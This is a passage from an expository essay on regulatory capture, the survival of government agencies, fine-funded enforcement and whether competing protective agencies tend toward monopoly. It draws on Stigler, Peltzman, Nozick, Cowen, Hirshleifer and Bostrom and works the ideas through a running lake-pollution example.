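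His explanation is that a small group whose members each have a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have little. Suppose the hundred producers sell fish to 10,000 households and want a law that keeps new producers off the lake. The law would raise each household's yearly spending on fish by 0.05, or 500 in total. Each producer would gain 4, or 400 in total, and the remaining 100 would cover the extra cost of running old plants that newcomers would have replaced. The households lose more than the producers gain, but no household will spend an evening fighting the law to save 0.05, and each producer has eighty times as much at stake. Each producer is tempted to leave the lobbying to the others, but a hundred people who know each other can collect a levy to fund it far more easily than 10,000 strangers can.

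Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States set higher limits where farmers owned more trucks, and where railways carried goods over longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks. This fits his theory, but states could also have produced the same pattern by setting limits to suit their roads and farms.

If the industry always won, regulators would set the price a monopolist would choose. Sam Peltzman, in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), showed why they usually stop short of it. His regulator wants political support, which rises with the industry's profits and falls as consumers pay more. He raises the price until

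support lost by raising the price slightly = support gained from the extra profit

Suppose producers earn a total profit of m(20 − m) when the regulator lets them charge m above cost. Profit peaks at 100, when m is 10. Suppose also that each increase of 1 in the price loses the regulator as much support as 8 of extra profit gains him. Raising m from 5 to 6 adds 9 to profit, so he gains support overall, but raising it from 6 to 7 adds only 7, so he stops at 6. Producers then earn 84 of the 100 they could earn as a monopoly, and consumers pay 4 less than a monopoly would charge.

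Peltzman concluded that regulators gain most from regulating industries that would otherwise be either very competitive or close to monopoly. In the example, a regulator earns producers' gratitude by raising m from 0 to 6, or consumers' gratitude by lowering it from 10 to 6, but gains nothing from an industry where m is already 6.

### What the agency knows

Neither theory explains why politicians let an agency favour the industry even when this harms the politicians themselves. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) traces the agency's power to information that politicians lack. In an earlier model by Tirole, a supervisor hides proof from the owner who employs him. The 1991 paper extends that model to an agency that reports to Congress about a regulated firm.

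Suppose the town council hires a company to treat the lake's waste. The job costs the company either 60 or 80, and the council doesn't know which. If the council pays a flat 80, a low-cost company keeps 20. The agency sometimes finds proof that the cost is 60, which would let the council pay only that much, so the company gains 20 if the agency stays silent. The council can reduce this gain by paying the company's actual costs plus a quarter of whatever it saves below 80. A low-cost company then gains only 5 from the agency's silence. But a company that keeps only a quarter of its savings has less reason to look for new ones. Laffont and Tirole find that the threat of capture pushes governments towards contracts like this, which weaken regulated firms' incentives to cut costs.

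Laffont and Tirole also reject the idea that regulation goes to whoever would pay most for it. They argue that a group has more power when it gains by keeping politicians ignorant. A producer who dumps waste has a reason to buy an inspector's silence about a bad test result. Swimmers want the inspector to publish the result, which is already his job, so they have no reason to pay him, even if clean water is worth more to them than dumping is to the producer.

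### Agencies that age

The political scientist Marver Bernstein proposed an earlier theory, based partly on Olney's letter, in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955). He described a four-stage life cycle for agencies. First, public anger about some abuse leads, after a long struggle, to a new law and an agency. The young agency is aggressive but inexperienced, and it faces a well-organised industry just as the public loses interest. In maturity, its staff avoid conflict, follow precedent and come to see their job as managing the industry more than policing it. In old age, the agency protects the existing firms, and Congress becomes reluctant to fund it.

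In the middle of its life, a regulatory agency drifts toward the industry it regulates without anyone having to buy or defeat it. Its supporters stop participating after the law passes, while the industry's lawyers come to every hearing. The result looks like capture only late in the agency's life, and even then the industry may have done little to cause it.

Bernstein based his theory on a few American commissions, and it predicts that agencies only become less strict as they age. According to Moss and Carpenter's summary, Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that mine safety enforcement depended on who led the agency and how much attention the public paid. This suggests that a new administration or a mining disaster can make an old agency strict again.

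### How to prove capture

In *Regulatory Capture* (2006), a review of the research, Ernesto Dal Bó called evidence on the causes and consequences of capture "scarce". Moss and Carpenter later thought this was still broadly true. Some of the better evidence concerns electricity. Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate found that households pay lower prices in American states where voters elect the regulators than in states where politicians appoint them. This suggests that appointed regulators favor companies more, though elected ones might also keep prices too low to pay for new power stations.

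Carpenter and Moss set a stricter standard of proof. They require anyone who alleges capture to say what the public interest requires, specifically enough for others to dispute it, and to show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry. The accuser must also show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2014), they argue that most research shows only a correlation between policy and the industry's wishes. The same correlation appears when the industry and the public want the same thing. The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* adds that regulators can also favour an industry through laziness or incompetence.

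Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas found that American workplace safety and environmental rules weighed more heavily on small firms, and called this predation by the firms that gained. Carpenter and Moss object that the pattern alone can't support such a conclusion. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports a current dispute over fixed costs. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed AI safety legislation that White House adviser David Sacks calls "regulatory capture" because big labs can afford it and startups can't. Amodei argues that only a law can make every lab comply, and safety advocates say that small models are dangerous too.

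Some well-known cases of capture look weaker under the stricter standard. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasters, and later writers blamed existing stations for wanting to keep out competitors. David Moss and Jonathan Decker found no evidence that the stations had applied improper pressure. The stations had little need to, because listeners and radio manufacturers also supported the decision. The Minerals Management Service regulated offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, and many people regard it as a classic captured agency. Christopher Carrigan found that the industry did influence the agency, but so did voters and legislators who wanted more drilling.

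This standard will miss some real capture, as Carpenter and Moss acknowledge. An industry that gets its way through private conversations leaves little evidence of intent, so the small number of proven cases is weak evidence that capture is rare.

Even proven capture may leave an agency worth keeping. Let B be the benefit of a regulation, K its cost and C the loss due to capture. Carpenter and Moss call capture strong when

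B − K − C < η

Here η is the smallest net benefit that makes the regulation worth having. On the lake, η is zero, B is 400 and K is 40. If the inspectors ignore the twenty largest plants, at a net loss of 4 each, C is 80 and the limit is still worth 280 a year. The producers would be better off without the inspectorate only if it ignored more than ninety plants. The law that keeps newcomers off the lake, by contrast, has no benefit to outweigh its cost, so the remedy is to repeal it.

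Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare and that industries now more often try to weaken regulation than to use it against competitors. If they are right, abolishing a captured agency is usually a mistake.

### Officials who change sides

The promise of a job is one of the few routes to capture that researchers can trace in records. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), studied American patent examiners, some of whom later joined firms that file patent applications. These examiners granted 10% to 20% more patents to the firms that eventually hired them. They were also more generous to other firms that might have hired them, which suggests that they were thinking about future jobs and not only a favourite firm. Later inventors cited these patents less often, a sign that the examiners had approved weaker ones.

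Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao studied a rule that restricts what US federal officials whose salaries exceed a threshold may do after they leave government. Many officials earned just less than the threshold. In agencies with broad powers that deal with well-paying industries, about a third of regulators appeared to give up roughly 5 per cent of their potential pay to stay below it. These regulators also issued fewer and less costly rules.

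Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia, Kevin Koh and Shivaram Rajgopal (2015) followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, through 284 cases of misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend such cases had generally been tougher while in government. They recovered more of the losses and were more likely to name the chief executive as a defendant.

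These findings are compatible if employers in the two fields reward different things. A lawyer's wins in hard cases are public and show law firms that he is worth hiring. An examiner who rejects a weak patent shows much less skill and annoys a possible employer. The producers on the lake could publish how much dumping each inspector finds, which would give a producer who wanted to hire a good engineer a reason to choose the strictest inspector. But a producer who mainly wanted leniency now could still offer a job to the most lenient one.

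Banning officials from taking such jobs would remove both incentives, but it would also make it harder to recruit skilled staff. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that hopes of a bank job explained leniency among bank supervisors, so banning supervisors from bank jobs might reduce expertise and achieve little.

### Do agencies die?

Agencies face competitive selection only if some disappear or shrink because of how they differ from the rest. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman sampled 175 American federal agencies that existed in 1923 and found that only 27 had disappeared by 1973, or 15 per cent in fifty years. That is about 0.3 per cent a year.

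Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, found that of 426 agencies created from 1946 onwards, 251 (59 per cent) had ended by the close of 1997. Dividing those 251 terminations by the agencies' combined years of existence gives a death rate of about 3.8 per cent a year, more than ten times Kaufman's.

Much of the gap comes from the way Kaufman chose his sample. He compared the agencies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973, so he missed any that politicians created after 1923 and abolished before 1973. Of the 421 agencies on his full list, 246 were newer ones that he included because they still existed in 1973. He also looked only at agencies inside the large cabinet departments, and these may be less likely to be abolished than independent agencies.

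Lewis also defined death broadly, counting an agency as ended if it lost its name, location and previous functions, even if its staff and some of its work continued elsewhere. When Congress abolished the ICC in 1995, for example, it gave the remaining duties to a new Surface Transportation Board. Lewis agrees that the federal government rarely gives up an activity once it has legal authority for it. A limit can therefore outlast several enforcers, and the higher death rate mostly shows that politicians often reorganise who enforces it.

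Neither count is limited to enforcers. The total number of agencies kept growing despite the deaths. ProMarket reports that the United States had 10 federal agencies with 15,000 workers in the early twentieth century, and 117 with 1.4 million workers in 2019. These figures evidently define an agency more narrowly than Lewis does.

### What survival rewards

Agencies in Lewis's data were most at risk when their political opponents came to power. An agency's yearly risk of termination was about 67 per cent higher when the president was from a different party than the president in office when it was created. The risk more than tripled when one party had controlled both Congress and the presidency at the agency's creation and the other party then gained control of both. Agencies created by an act of Congress were about half as likely to be terminated as those created by executive order. Lewis's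 *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (2004) reports that agencies with more legal protection from presidents last longer.

This selects for agencies with legal protection, whatever their attitude to enforcement. If one party closes agencies it finds too strict and the other closes those it finds too friendly to business, the effects partly cancel out as power changes hands. The agencies that survive should be those that both parties can tolerate or that neither can easily abolish.

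Competition for money doesn't seem to kill agencies. Lewis found that their risk of death falls when politicians create many new agencies, perhaps because tax revenue tends to grow at such times. Kaufman had expected the added competition to raise the risk. *Why Perceived Size Matters for Agency Termination* (2016) notes that recent research finds budget size has only a very small effect on whether an agency survives, and argues that its perceived size matters more.

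Allies may help an agency survive more than money does. *Policy Networks and the US Congressional Efforts to Terminate* (2012) compares four agencies that Congress tried to abolish in the 1980s and 1990s. The National Endowment for the Arts survived, which the study attributes to a lively network of supporters. Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment, the ICC and the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had controlled airline routes and fares.

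The Civil Aeronautics Board and the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) were the standard examples of captured agencies. Most airlines opposed deregulation, as did the trucking companies that the ICC shielded from competition, but they couldn't save either agency. An industry's support does not guarantee an agency's survival. It may still have delayed the end, since the ICC lasted 108 years.

Good results can protect an agency, but politicians find them hard to judge. In *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004), Carpenter and Lewis assume that creating an agency is risky and that closing one is costly and hard to undo, so politicians wait to learn from its failures. Suppose a town council thinks a new inspectorate is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one allows a serious spill in one year out of twenty, and a bad one in one year out of five. Replacing the inspectorate is expensive,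 so the council will close it only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the inspectorate is bad. If a spill happens in the first year, the chance that the inspectorate is bad rises to 80 per cent, and the council closes it. If the first spill comes after five clean years, the chance is only 63 per cent, and the council keeps it. Politicians can therefore close a good agency because of early bad luck, while a bad one that is lucky at first becomes harder to remove.

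An agency can even endanger itself by doing its task well. The Bureau of Agricultural Economics angered members of Congress with unwelcome forecasts of cotton prices, and offended southern conservatives with a study of a Mississippi community that touched on race. President Eisenhower's secretary of agriculture abolished it. The bureau did research, but an inspector who reports breaches by powerful producers risks similar treatment. An inspectorate that has stopped all dumping faces a milder form of the problem, because it has no violations to point to when it must justify its existence.

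### Living on fines

An agency that keeps the fines it collects has an even stronger reason not to finish its task. On the lake, an inspectorate funded by fines would lose 40 a year if it made the 40 visits that deter everyone, because it would have no fines to collect. If it made 39 visits, which deter nobody, the lake would be filthy, but the inspectorate would have 351 left from its fines after paying for the visits.

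This inspectorate has drifted from preventing breaches to collecting money from them. The producers haven't captured it, since each of them would be better off if it made the fortieth visit. It looks diligent and strict because it punishes 39 offenders a year.

If several lakes had inspectorates funded only by the fines they collected, selection would make the problem worse. Inspectorates that deterred dumping would go bankrupt, while those that let a little continue could hire more staff and take over other lakes.

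American police work under a version of this arrangement called civil asset forfeiture, which lets them take property they suspect is connected to crime without convicting its owner. Since 1984 federal law has let agencies keep much of what they seize, and local police who help in a federal case can receive up to 80 per cent. About 40 per cent of the police managers John Worrall surveyed in a 2001 study said they needed forfeiture money to supplement their budgets.

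Police can keep the cash they seize from drug dealers but must destroy the drugs, so they can profit by letting a sale go ahead instead of preventing it. In 1994, J. Mitchell Miller and Lance Selva described how officers sometimes let a dealer sell his drugs first so that they could seize the money. Their evidence is Miller's account of a few operations from his time working undercover with narcotics officers, so it doesn't show how common the practice was.

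Katherine Baicker and Mireille Jacobson found in *Finders Keepers* (2007) that local governments took back a significant part of forfeiture income by cutting police budgets when seizures rose. Police responded to the money they had left after these cuts rather than the share the law promised them. However, more seizures don't necessarily mean worse policing, because taking a dealer's cash also makes dealing less profitable.

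If fines go to a town council instead of the police, the council is the one tempted to use enforcement to raise money. Thomas Garrett and Gary Wagner found in *Red Ink in the Rearview Mirror* (2009) that police in North Carolina issued more traffic tickets in the year after a county's revenue fell, but no fewer after it rose. In 2015, the US Department of Justice reported that the city of Ferguson, Missouri, expected fines and fees to provide almost a quarter of its general revenue, and that officials had urged the police chief to write more tickets. Rebecca Goldstein, Michael Sances and Hye Young You found that police in cities that rely more on fines and fees solve a smaller share of violent crimes. Raising revenue may leave officers less time to solve crimes, though cities short of money may also have weaker police for other reasons.

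The lake's producers could remove the temptation by funding the inspectorate with a fixed levy and sharing any fines equally among themselves. With 39 visits, each producer would get back 3.9 in fines but lose 4 to dumping and also pay for the inspections, so the group would want the fortieth visit. This works because the people who share the fines also suffer from the breaches. It would work less well in a town that collects most of its fines from passing motorists or from residents with little influence over the council.

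## Whether competing protective agencies become a monopoly

Police forces and regulators seldom face competitors, because the state forbids anyone else to do their work. Without a state, people could still buy protection from firms called protective agencies, which would also settle disputes. Several agencies might serve the same area, and since the 1970s philosophers and economists have argued about whether they would keep competing or become a single ruler.

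The number of agencies matters for the lake. Suppose ten agencies have ten producers each as clients, and each agency does whatever leaves its own clients richest. A client who dumps gains 4. His nine fellow clients lose about 0.7 between them, and the other 7.3 of harm falls on people who pay some other agency, so his own agency defends his right to dump. An agency with n clients would rather stop them dumping only if

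(n − 1) × 8/99 > 4

This takes at least 51 clients, the same number Schelling's club of keepers needed. Small agencies can keep the lake clean only by agreement, whereas an agency that serves most of the producers would want the limit for its own clients' sake.

### Nozick's path to a single agency

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick (1974) tried to show that a state could grow out of such a market without anyone planning it. He starts from Locke's state of nature, where people who judge their own cases punish too harshly, which leads to feuds. The first steps out of it are voluntary. People form associations whose members all come to the aid of any member who calls. But then everyone is always on call, and a quarrelsome member can drag the rest into his fights. So they hire specialists and adopt a procedure for deciding which complaints are sound.

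Force comes in when a client of one agency accuses a client of another and the agencies disagree about who is right. Nozick considers three outcomes:

- One agency wins all the fights, and the loser's clients move to the winner.
- Each agency wins near its own headquarters. Clients on the wrong side move house or change agency, and a border forms.
- The agencies are evenly matched. To avoid constant fighting, they agree to accept the rulings of a common court.

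In each case, almost everyone in an area ends up under one system of justice. Evenly matched agencies get there by agreement. When one agency always wins, force settles the fights, but the rival disappears because clients want the strongest seller. Unlike most goods, protection has a value that depends on how strong other people's protectors are. Suppose one agency serves 60 producers, another serves 40, and the larger always wins. The larger can protect a client against all 99 other producers, while the smaller can protect him only against the 39 who share his agency. If ten of the smaller agency's clients leave, those who stay have protection against only 29, so each departure gives the next client more reason to go. This is displacement by selection for strength, so an agency that judged cases more fairly but lost its fights would shrink.

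The last step of Nozick's argument again relies on force. The dominant agency forbids people who haven't hired an agency from punishing its clients by methods it considers unreliable. Nozick argues that it owes these people compensation for the ban and can provide it by protecting them too, which makes the agency a minimal state. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that the ban violates their rights regardless of compensation. He also thinks that one agency could come to dominate, but that stalemates and stable markets are more likely. He rejects the idea that agencies with a common court amount to a monopoly, citing the libertarian writer Roy Childs, who joked that by the same reasoning the world's farmers have a monopoly on food.

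### The cost of fighting and the size of agencies

The economist David Friedman, in *The Machinery of Freedom* (1973), expected agencies to bargain because fighting is expensive. If two agencies dispute a claim worth 10 and a battle would cost each of them 30, even the winner would have been better off paying the claim. Murray Rothbard made the same point in an article published by Mises Daily, and added that battles would drive clients away. He also thought Nozick had contradicted himself, because Nozick's agencies are supposed to act in good faith, yet at least one side in any battle must be an aggressor. That doesn't seem to follow, because two honest agencies can reach different verdicts on the same evidence.

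Friedman also doubted that large agencies would have much advantage. In a passage quoted by Econlib, he guessed that the number of agencies would be "nearer 10,000 than 3", and that one protecting a million people would be far above the best size. Some research on existing police and guards fits this. Fegley and Growette Bostaph (2018), in *Is bigger better?*, studied police departments in a thinly populated western American state and found no evidence that merging them makes them more efficient. Meehan (2017), in *Do Economies of Scale Exist in Private Protection?*, found that private security firms become larger and fewer as regulation gets stricter. If protection naturally favoured large firms, they should be largest and fewest where regulation is light.

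This evidence counts against the idea that large forces are cheaper to run, but it is only weak evidence against Nozick's argument, in which the large agency wins by defeating its rivals by force. American guard companies don't attack one another because the police would stop them, so a client loses nothing by choosing a small one.

One of Bryan Caplan's students asked him why states have lasted for thousands of years if size matters so little. Caplan answered, also on Econlib, that early populations bought so little protection that each locality had room for only one firm, which then became a government, but that the market has since grown enough for many firms. His answer may explain how states began, but it leaves open whether a modern market would stay divided if one firm tried to conquer the others.

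### Agencies that refuse to deal with newcomers

In *Law as a Public Good* (1992), the economist Tyler Cowen argued that protective agencies able to cooperate well enough to avoid war could also cooperate against their clients. He called protection a network industry, meaning one in which competitors must cooperate to do business at all, as banks do when they accept one another's cheques. In *Rejoinder to David Friedman on the Economics of Anarchy* (1994), he wrote that a shopper doesn't care if his supermarket is in a price war, but an agency's client would care if other agencies ignored its decisions. A network of agencies could therefore ruin a newcomer by refusing to deal with it. With newcomers shut out, the members could divide up the territory and start to tax.

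Friedman replied in 1994 that agencies need only separate agreements between pairs, and that these don't help a whole industry collude. Cowen answered that what matters is the number of independent authorities that can give a final ruling, and that this number would be small however many police forces there were. In 1999 he and Daniel Sutter called the general problem the "paradox of cooperation", meaning that whatever helps people cooperate for good purposes also helps them form cartels.

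Bryan Caplan and Edward Stringham (2003), in *Networks, Law, and the Paradox of Cooperation*, answered that an agreement to arbitrate enforces itself, because an agency that breaks it has to fight over every dispute, whereas an agreement to fix prices is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose ten agencies have ten clients each and spend 2 on protecting each client. Competition keeps the price at 3, so each agency earns 10. If they all agree to charge 5, each earns 30. But an agency that quietly charges 4.9 and attracts five more clients earns 43.5. The agencies would therefore need someone to enforce this limit on competition among them.

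The same difference appears in boycotts. Caplan (1993), in *Outline of a Critique of Tyler Cowen's "Law as a Public Good"*, noted that firms avoid a violent agency without being forced to, because dealing with one is dangerous. But a firm that boycotts a price-cutter gives up profitable business for the benefit of its competitors. He conceded that a strong enough network could make its members boycott price-cutters, but he expected the network among protection agencies to be weak because most crime is local, disputes between any two agencies would be rare, and an expelled agency could still patrol streets and guard buildings.

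In their rejoinder, *Conflict, Cooperation and Competition in Anarchy*, Cowen and Sutter (2005) accept that collusion takes more organisation than arbitration, but argue that arbitration already takes a lot. They describe two agencies, Able and Baker, whose clients are in dispute. Each agency can insist or back down. Each would most like to insist while the other backs down, and would least like a fight. In both stable outcomes, one agency insists and the other yields, regardless of whose client is right. An agency that kept yielding would lose its clients to tougher agencies.

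An arbitrator can solve the problem if each agency expects the other to follow his ruling. If he rules against Baker, Able will insist on the ruling, so Baker does best to yield. But the agencies first have to decide who may arbitrate, which rules apply, who belongs to the network and how to expel a member that ignores a ruling. A network that can do all this can also vote to exclude a newcomer and forbid its members to arbitrate with the newcomer. It can expel members that disobey and stop hiring arbitrators who take the newcomer's cases.

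Cowen and Sutter add that a majority could use the threat of expulsion to change a member's laws. On the lake, nine agencies that wanted clean water could threaten to expel a tenth agency that let its clients dump. Small agencies could therefore enforce the limit, but only with a power they could also use against newcomers.

The answer depends on whether a member would obey an order to refuse to deal with a peaceful newcomer. Suppose obeying costs Able 20 a year in fights, and disobeying carries a one-in-two chance of expulsion from a network worth 50 a year. Disobeying then costs 25 on average, so Able obeys. If Able could keep 40 of the 50 after expulsion, by joining another network or making separate agreements with its neighbours, disobeying would cost only 5 on average and Able would deal with the newcomer. Cowen's conclusion therefore depends on an expelled agency having nowhere else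 to go. It also requires the other members to expel Able, although each would then have to fight Able over its own disputes.

Existing networks give examples of both. Caplan and Stringham describe a group of New England banks that cleared their notes through the Suffolk Bank of Boston. According to a passage reproduced in *In Pre-Antitrust U.S. Banking, Networks (Clearinghouses) Arose* (2020), some members found its rules too restrictive, and many left when a rival opened in 1858. Cowen and Sutter point to the National Collegiate Athletic Association, which American colleges founded in the early 1900s to enforce a useful limit on violence in football. But in 1952 it adopted measures to punish colleges that paid their players, and a rival association failed to break the cartel. Antitrust lawsuits eventually did, and since 2025 colleges have been able to pay athletes directly.

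Even the cases of healthy competition are hard to apply to a stateless society. Caplan admits that antitrust law may be what keeps the banks within a credit card network competing. The banks in these networks also couldn't use armed force against their rivals, as protective agencies could.

### When fighting produces a winner

Whether armed agencies would stay in balance depends partly on how much a small advantage is worth in a fight. The economist Jack Hirshleifer modelled this in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995). His rivals divide their resources between production and fighting. If two sides put F₁ and F₂ into fighting, side 1 wins with probability

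F₁ᵐ/(F₁ᵐ + F₂ᵐ)

or, in another reading, takes that share of whatever they are fighting over. The exponent m measures how decisive fighting is. A side that puts in twice as much effort as its rival wins 59 per cent of the time when m is 0.5, 67 per cent when m is 1, and 89 per cent when m is 3.

High decisiveness leads to a single winner because the clients an agency wins in one round help pay for its next fight. Suppose two agencies start with 60 and 40 per cent of the clients, spend the same proportion of their income on fighting, and divide the clients after each round according to the formula. The ratio of their shares starts at 1.5, and each round raises it to the power m. When m is 0.5, the larger agency's share falls from 60 per cent to 55 and then to 52.5, approaching an equal split. When m is 1, the shares stay the same. When m is 3, the larger agency has 77 per cent after one round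 and 97.5 per cent after two.

This weakens the argument that agencies won't fight because fighting is expensive. A war that ends after two rounds may cost the winner less than it gains from having no rival for the next fifty years. Fighting is also more decisive when clients switch to the winner, because an agency that wins 60 per cent of its battles may attract far more than 60 per cent of the clients.

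Military technology also affects m. Hirshleifer's example of low decisiveness was the western front in the First World War, where trenches and machine guns kept even a much stronger side from gaining much ground. In the Second World War, tanks and aircraft let the stronger side break through.

A balance between agencies can last and still be wasteful. In the simplest version of the model, two equal rivals who each choose the most profitable level of fighting end up spending a share

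m/(2 − m)

of their resources on it. When m is 0.5, that is a third of everything they have, compared with the 4 per cent of earnings that inspection takes on the lake. With ten equal rivals, the share is 47 per cent. As m approaches 1, fighting absorbs nearly everything, and the rivals may not have enough left to live on. Hirshleifer concluded that anarchy is fragile and survives only if fighting has strongly diminishing returns.

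*Public choice and the economic analysis of anarchy* (Powell and Stringham, 2009) describes how other economists have softened this result. Kevin Dowd objected that Hirshleifer had left out private judges, who let rivals settle disputes and keep trading. Herschel Grossman and two co-authors separated the resources people fight over from the time and effort they spend fighting, and found that anarchy could then survive without strongly diminishing returns. Kjell Hausken allowed for free riding within each group. If every fighter would rather leave the fighting to his comrades, there is less of it, which helps society as a whole.

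### Iceland's chieftains

Medieval Iceland is the most cited example of competing protectors. For more than 300 years after its settlement in the ninth century, it had laws and courts but no king and no police. According to Powell and Stringham's summary of Friedman's 1979 study, each farmer attached himself to a chieftain, who represented him in the legal system, and he could switch chieftains without moving house. The winner of a case received a claim to compensation, which he could sell to someone stronger if he was too weak to collect it. A defendant who ignored the ruling became an outlaw and lost the law's protection. Friedman estimated from the sagas that even in the most violent years, killings and executions were about as frequent as murders and similar killings in the modern United States.

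The balance did not last. Iceland originally had a few dozen chieftaincies, which their holders could sell, inherit or combine. By the early thirteenth century, about six families held most of them. In a district where one family owned every chieftaincy, a dissatisfied farmer had no other chieftain nearby to switch to. The families then fought one another for decades, and between 1262 and 1264 the Icelanders accepted the king of Norway as their ruler.

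Competition among Iceland's protectors lasted longer than the United States has so far, but it ended in a monopoly. Some writers blame the king, who had encouraged the feuding families. Others blame a church tithe from the 1090s, half of which went to chieftains who owned churches and church land, giving them income that didn't depend on satisfying their followers. If either explanation is right, competition might have lasted longer without such interference. But power became concentrated largely through purchase and inheritance, which Nozick leaves out of his account, where agencies fight and clients switch between them.

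### The Sicilian mafia

The sociologist Diego Gambetta argued in *The Sicilian Mafia* (1993) that mafiosi are in the business of selling protection. The business grew up in the nineteenth century, when Sicilians had good reason to distrust both one another and the new Italian state. Gambetta thought it tends towards monopoly for much the same reason as Nozick did. Unlike a mediocre car, which still runs, a protector who is weaker than his rivals offers hardly any protection.

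The mafia's history includes all three of Nozick's outcomes. Each family controlled its own territory and left neighbouring ones to other families. In the late 1950s, the leading families set up a commission to settle disputes between them. In the early 1980s, a faction from the town of Corleone killed hundreds of its rivals and took over the commission. The agreement among the families didn't prevent one group from seizing control by force, and it gave that group an existing body to rule through.

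Mafiosi also enforce limits on competition. They enforce price-fixing agreements among traders and make sure building firms take turns winning public contracts. In Palermo, a radio taxi driver could win a fare by lying about how close he was to the caller, but if every driver lied, customers would wait too long and stop calling. Gambetta suggested that drivers were honest because they feared the mafia. Customers gain from the drivers' honesty and lose from price-fixing, but a protector who works for whoever pays has no reason to prefer one kind of limit to the other.

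The mafia is an imperfect test of what would happen without a state. Its families have to stay small and secretive to avoid arrest, which may have kept them from merging. The police also jailed many of the Corleone leaders in the 1990s, before anyone could see whether their control would last.

### Bandits who settle

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) that a protector with no rivals does better by taking only part of what his clients own. A roving bandit steals all he can carry, because whatever he leaves behind will go to the next bandit. A stationary bandit, who controls one territory and expects to stay, takes a regular share. He leaves people enough to make work worthwhile, and he pays for things that raise output because he will get part of the increase.

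On the lake, suppose a bandit takes 30 per cent of what the producers earn. With no limit on dumping, he collects 180 a year. If he spends 40 on inspections and the producers stop dumping, he collects 300 and keeps 260, and each producer keeps 7 instead of 4.2. The bandit gains from enforcing the limit only if he takes more than a tenth of the producers' earnings, because inspections cost 40 and raise those earnings by 400. But if he expects a rival to drive him out next month, he does better to seize the boats. Olson's argument therefore favours a secure monopoly over competition, although the monopolist can still charge as much as the producers will bear.

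Raúl Sánchez de la Sierra tested the theory in *On the Origins of the State* (2020), using data he collected on armed groups in eastern Congo. Miners there can hide gold in a pocket, but coltan, an ore used in electronics, is too bulky to hide easily. When the price of coltan soared in 2000, armed groups settled at coltan mines, where they provided protection and taxed the output. When gold became more valuable, they settled instead in the villages where gold miners spent their money. There they sold mining permits, taxed the inhabitants and set up administrations. People were better off when a militia or the Congolese army settled among them.

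These findings support Olson's account of why bandits settle and suggest that a protector's behaviour depends on what he can tax. They give less support to the idea that one protector eventually takes over everywhere. More than a hundred armed groups have operated in eastern Congo, many with a local monopoly. This most resembles Nozick's outcome in which each agency wins its fights close to home.

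How much producers can hide also affects whether a settled bandit would enforce a limit. If the lake's producers could conceal so much of their catch that he collected only 5 per cent of their earnings, he would let them dump, because clean water would bring him an extra 20 a year and inspections would cost him 40.

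## Competition between states and the limits each enforces at home

A protective agency that defeats every rival in its territory becomes a state, but it still competes with neighbouring states. If a limit it enforces at home leaves it poorer or weaker than they are, keeping that limit may be dangerous. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Nick Bostrom (2004) argues that competition between powers will eventually undo such limits unless a single authority governs the whole world.

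### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom writes about a far future in which people may be able to run human minds as software and copy them at will. He fears that minds that only work would outcompete minds that also make time for friendship, music and play. But his argument applies to any limit that makes people less productive. Suppose the fishers on a lake agree not to fish on Sundays. Anyone who broke the agreement would take customers from the rest, yet they would all rather have the day off than the money they would make if everyone worked. The agreement leaves them better off but lowers their catch.

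Bostrom grants that a local power can protect a practice like this within its borders, for example by taxing those who work all week and subsidising those who don't. But he argues that the power will produce less than it could unless its policy is the most productive one. Rival powers that care only about production will outperform it, and in the long run it will become marginal, die out or give up its limits. Selection, which it had suppressed among its own people, "would simply reemerge at a higher level".

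A power that foresees its decline may relax the limits it enforces at home while it is still as strong as its rivals. Producers would then lose their Sundays off just as they would under selection, though the cause would be the state's response to incentives.

Hobbes compared kings to gladiators but thought their rivalry bearable. He argued that the forts and guns along their borders also protect the farms and workshops behind them, so constant hostility between kings does not cause the misery of a war among individuals. Rivalry also gives a king a reason to enforce any limit that makes his subjects more productive, because they pay for the guns. It gives him an equally good reason to abolish limits that reduce production, such as a ban on Sunday fishing.

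### How fast a restrained power loses ground

Suppose two powers start with equal output. One keeps its limits and grows at 2 per cent a year, while the other has none and grows at 3 per cent. After t years, the slower power's share of their joint output is

1.02ᵗ/(1.02ᵗ + 1.03ᵗ)

The figure is 48 per cent after ten years, 27 per cent after a century, 5 per cent after three centuries and under 1 per cent after five centuries.

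The slower power's output still grows, to seven times its original size after a century and about 20,000 times after five centuries, if growth can last that long. Bostrom therefore distinguishes dying out from merely holding a shrinking share of the world's wealth. He considers both disastrous, because the faster power takes unowned resources that others could have put to better use. People who only want to keep their own Sundays may not mind, provided the faster power leaves them alone.

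The calculation also assumes that the limit slows growth. If the ban on Sunday fishing instead cuts output once, by a tenth, and both powers then grow at 3 per cent, the restrained power's share falls to 47 per cent and stays there. A one-off loss of output does slow growth when a population expands as fast as its income allows, as Bostrom expects of minds that can copy themselves. Populations in rich countries don't expand this way, since many couples have far fewer children than they could support.

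A growth gap would also have to last for centuries, and past gaps have not. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1 per cent of world output to about 15 per cent, but its share fell again as other countries industrialised. He argues that technology now changes too quickly for selection to spread the institutions that suit any one stage of it. If a new technology swapped the two growth rates every 25 years, the restrained power's share would fall to 44 per cent and then return to 50. But Assadi warns that technological change may eventually slow or stop, which would give selection time to work.

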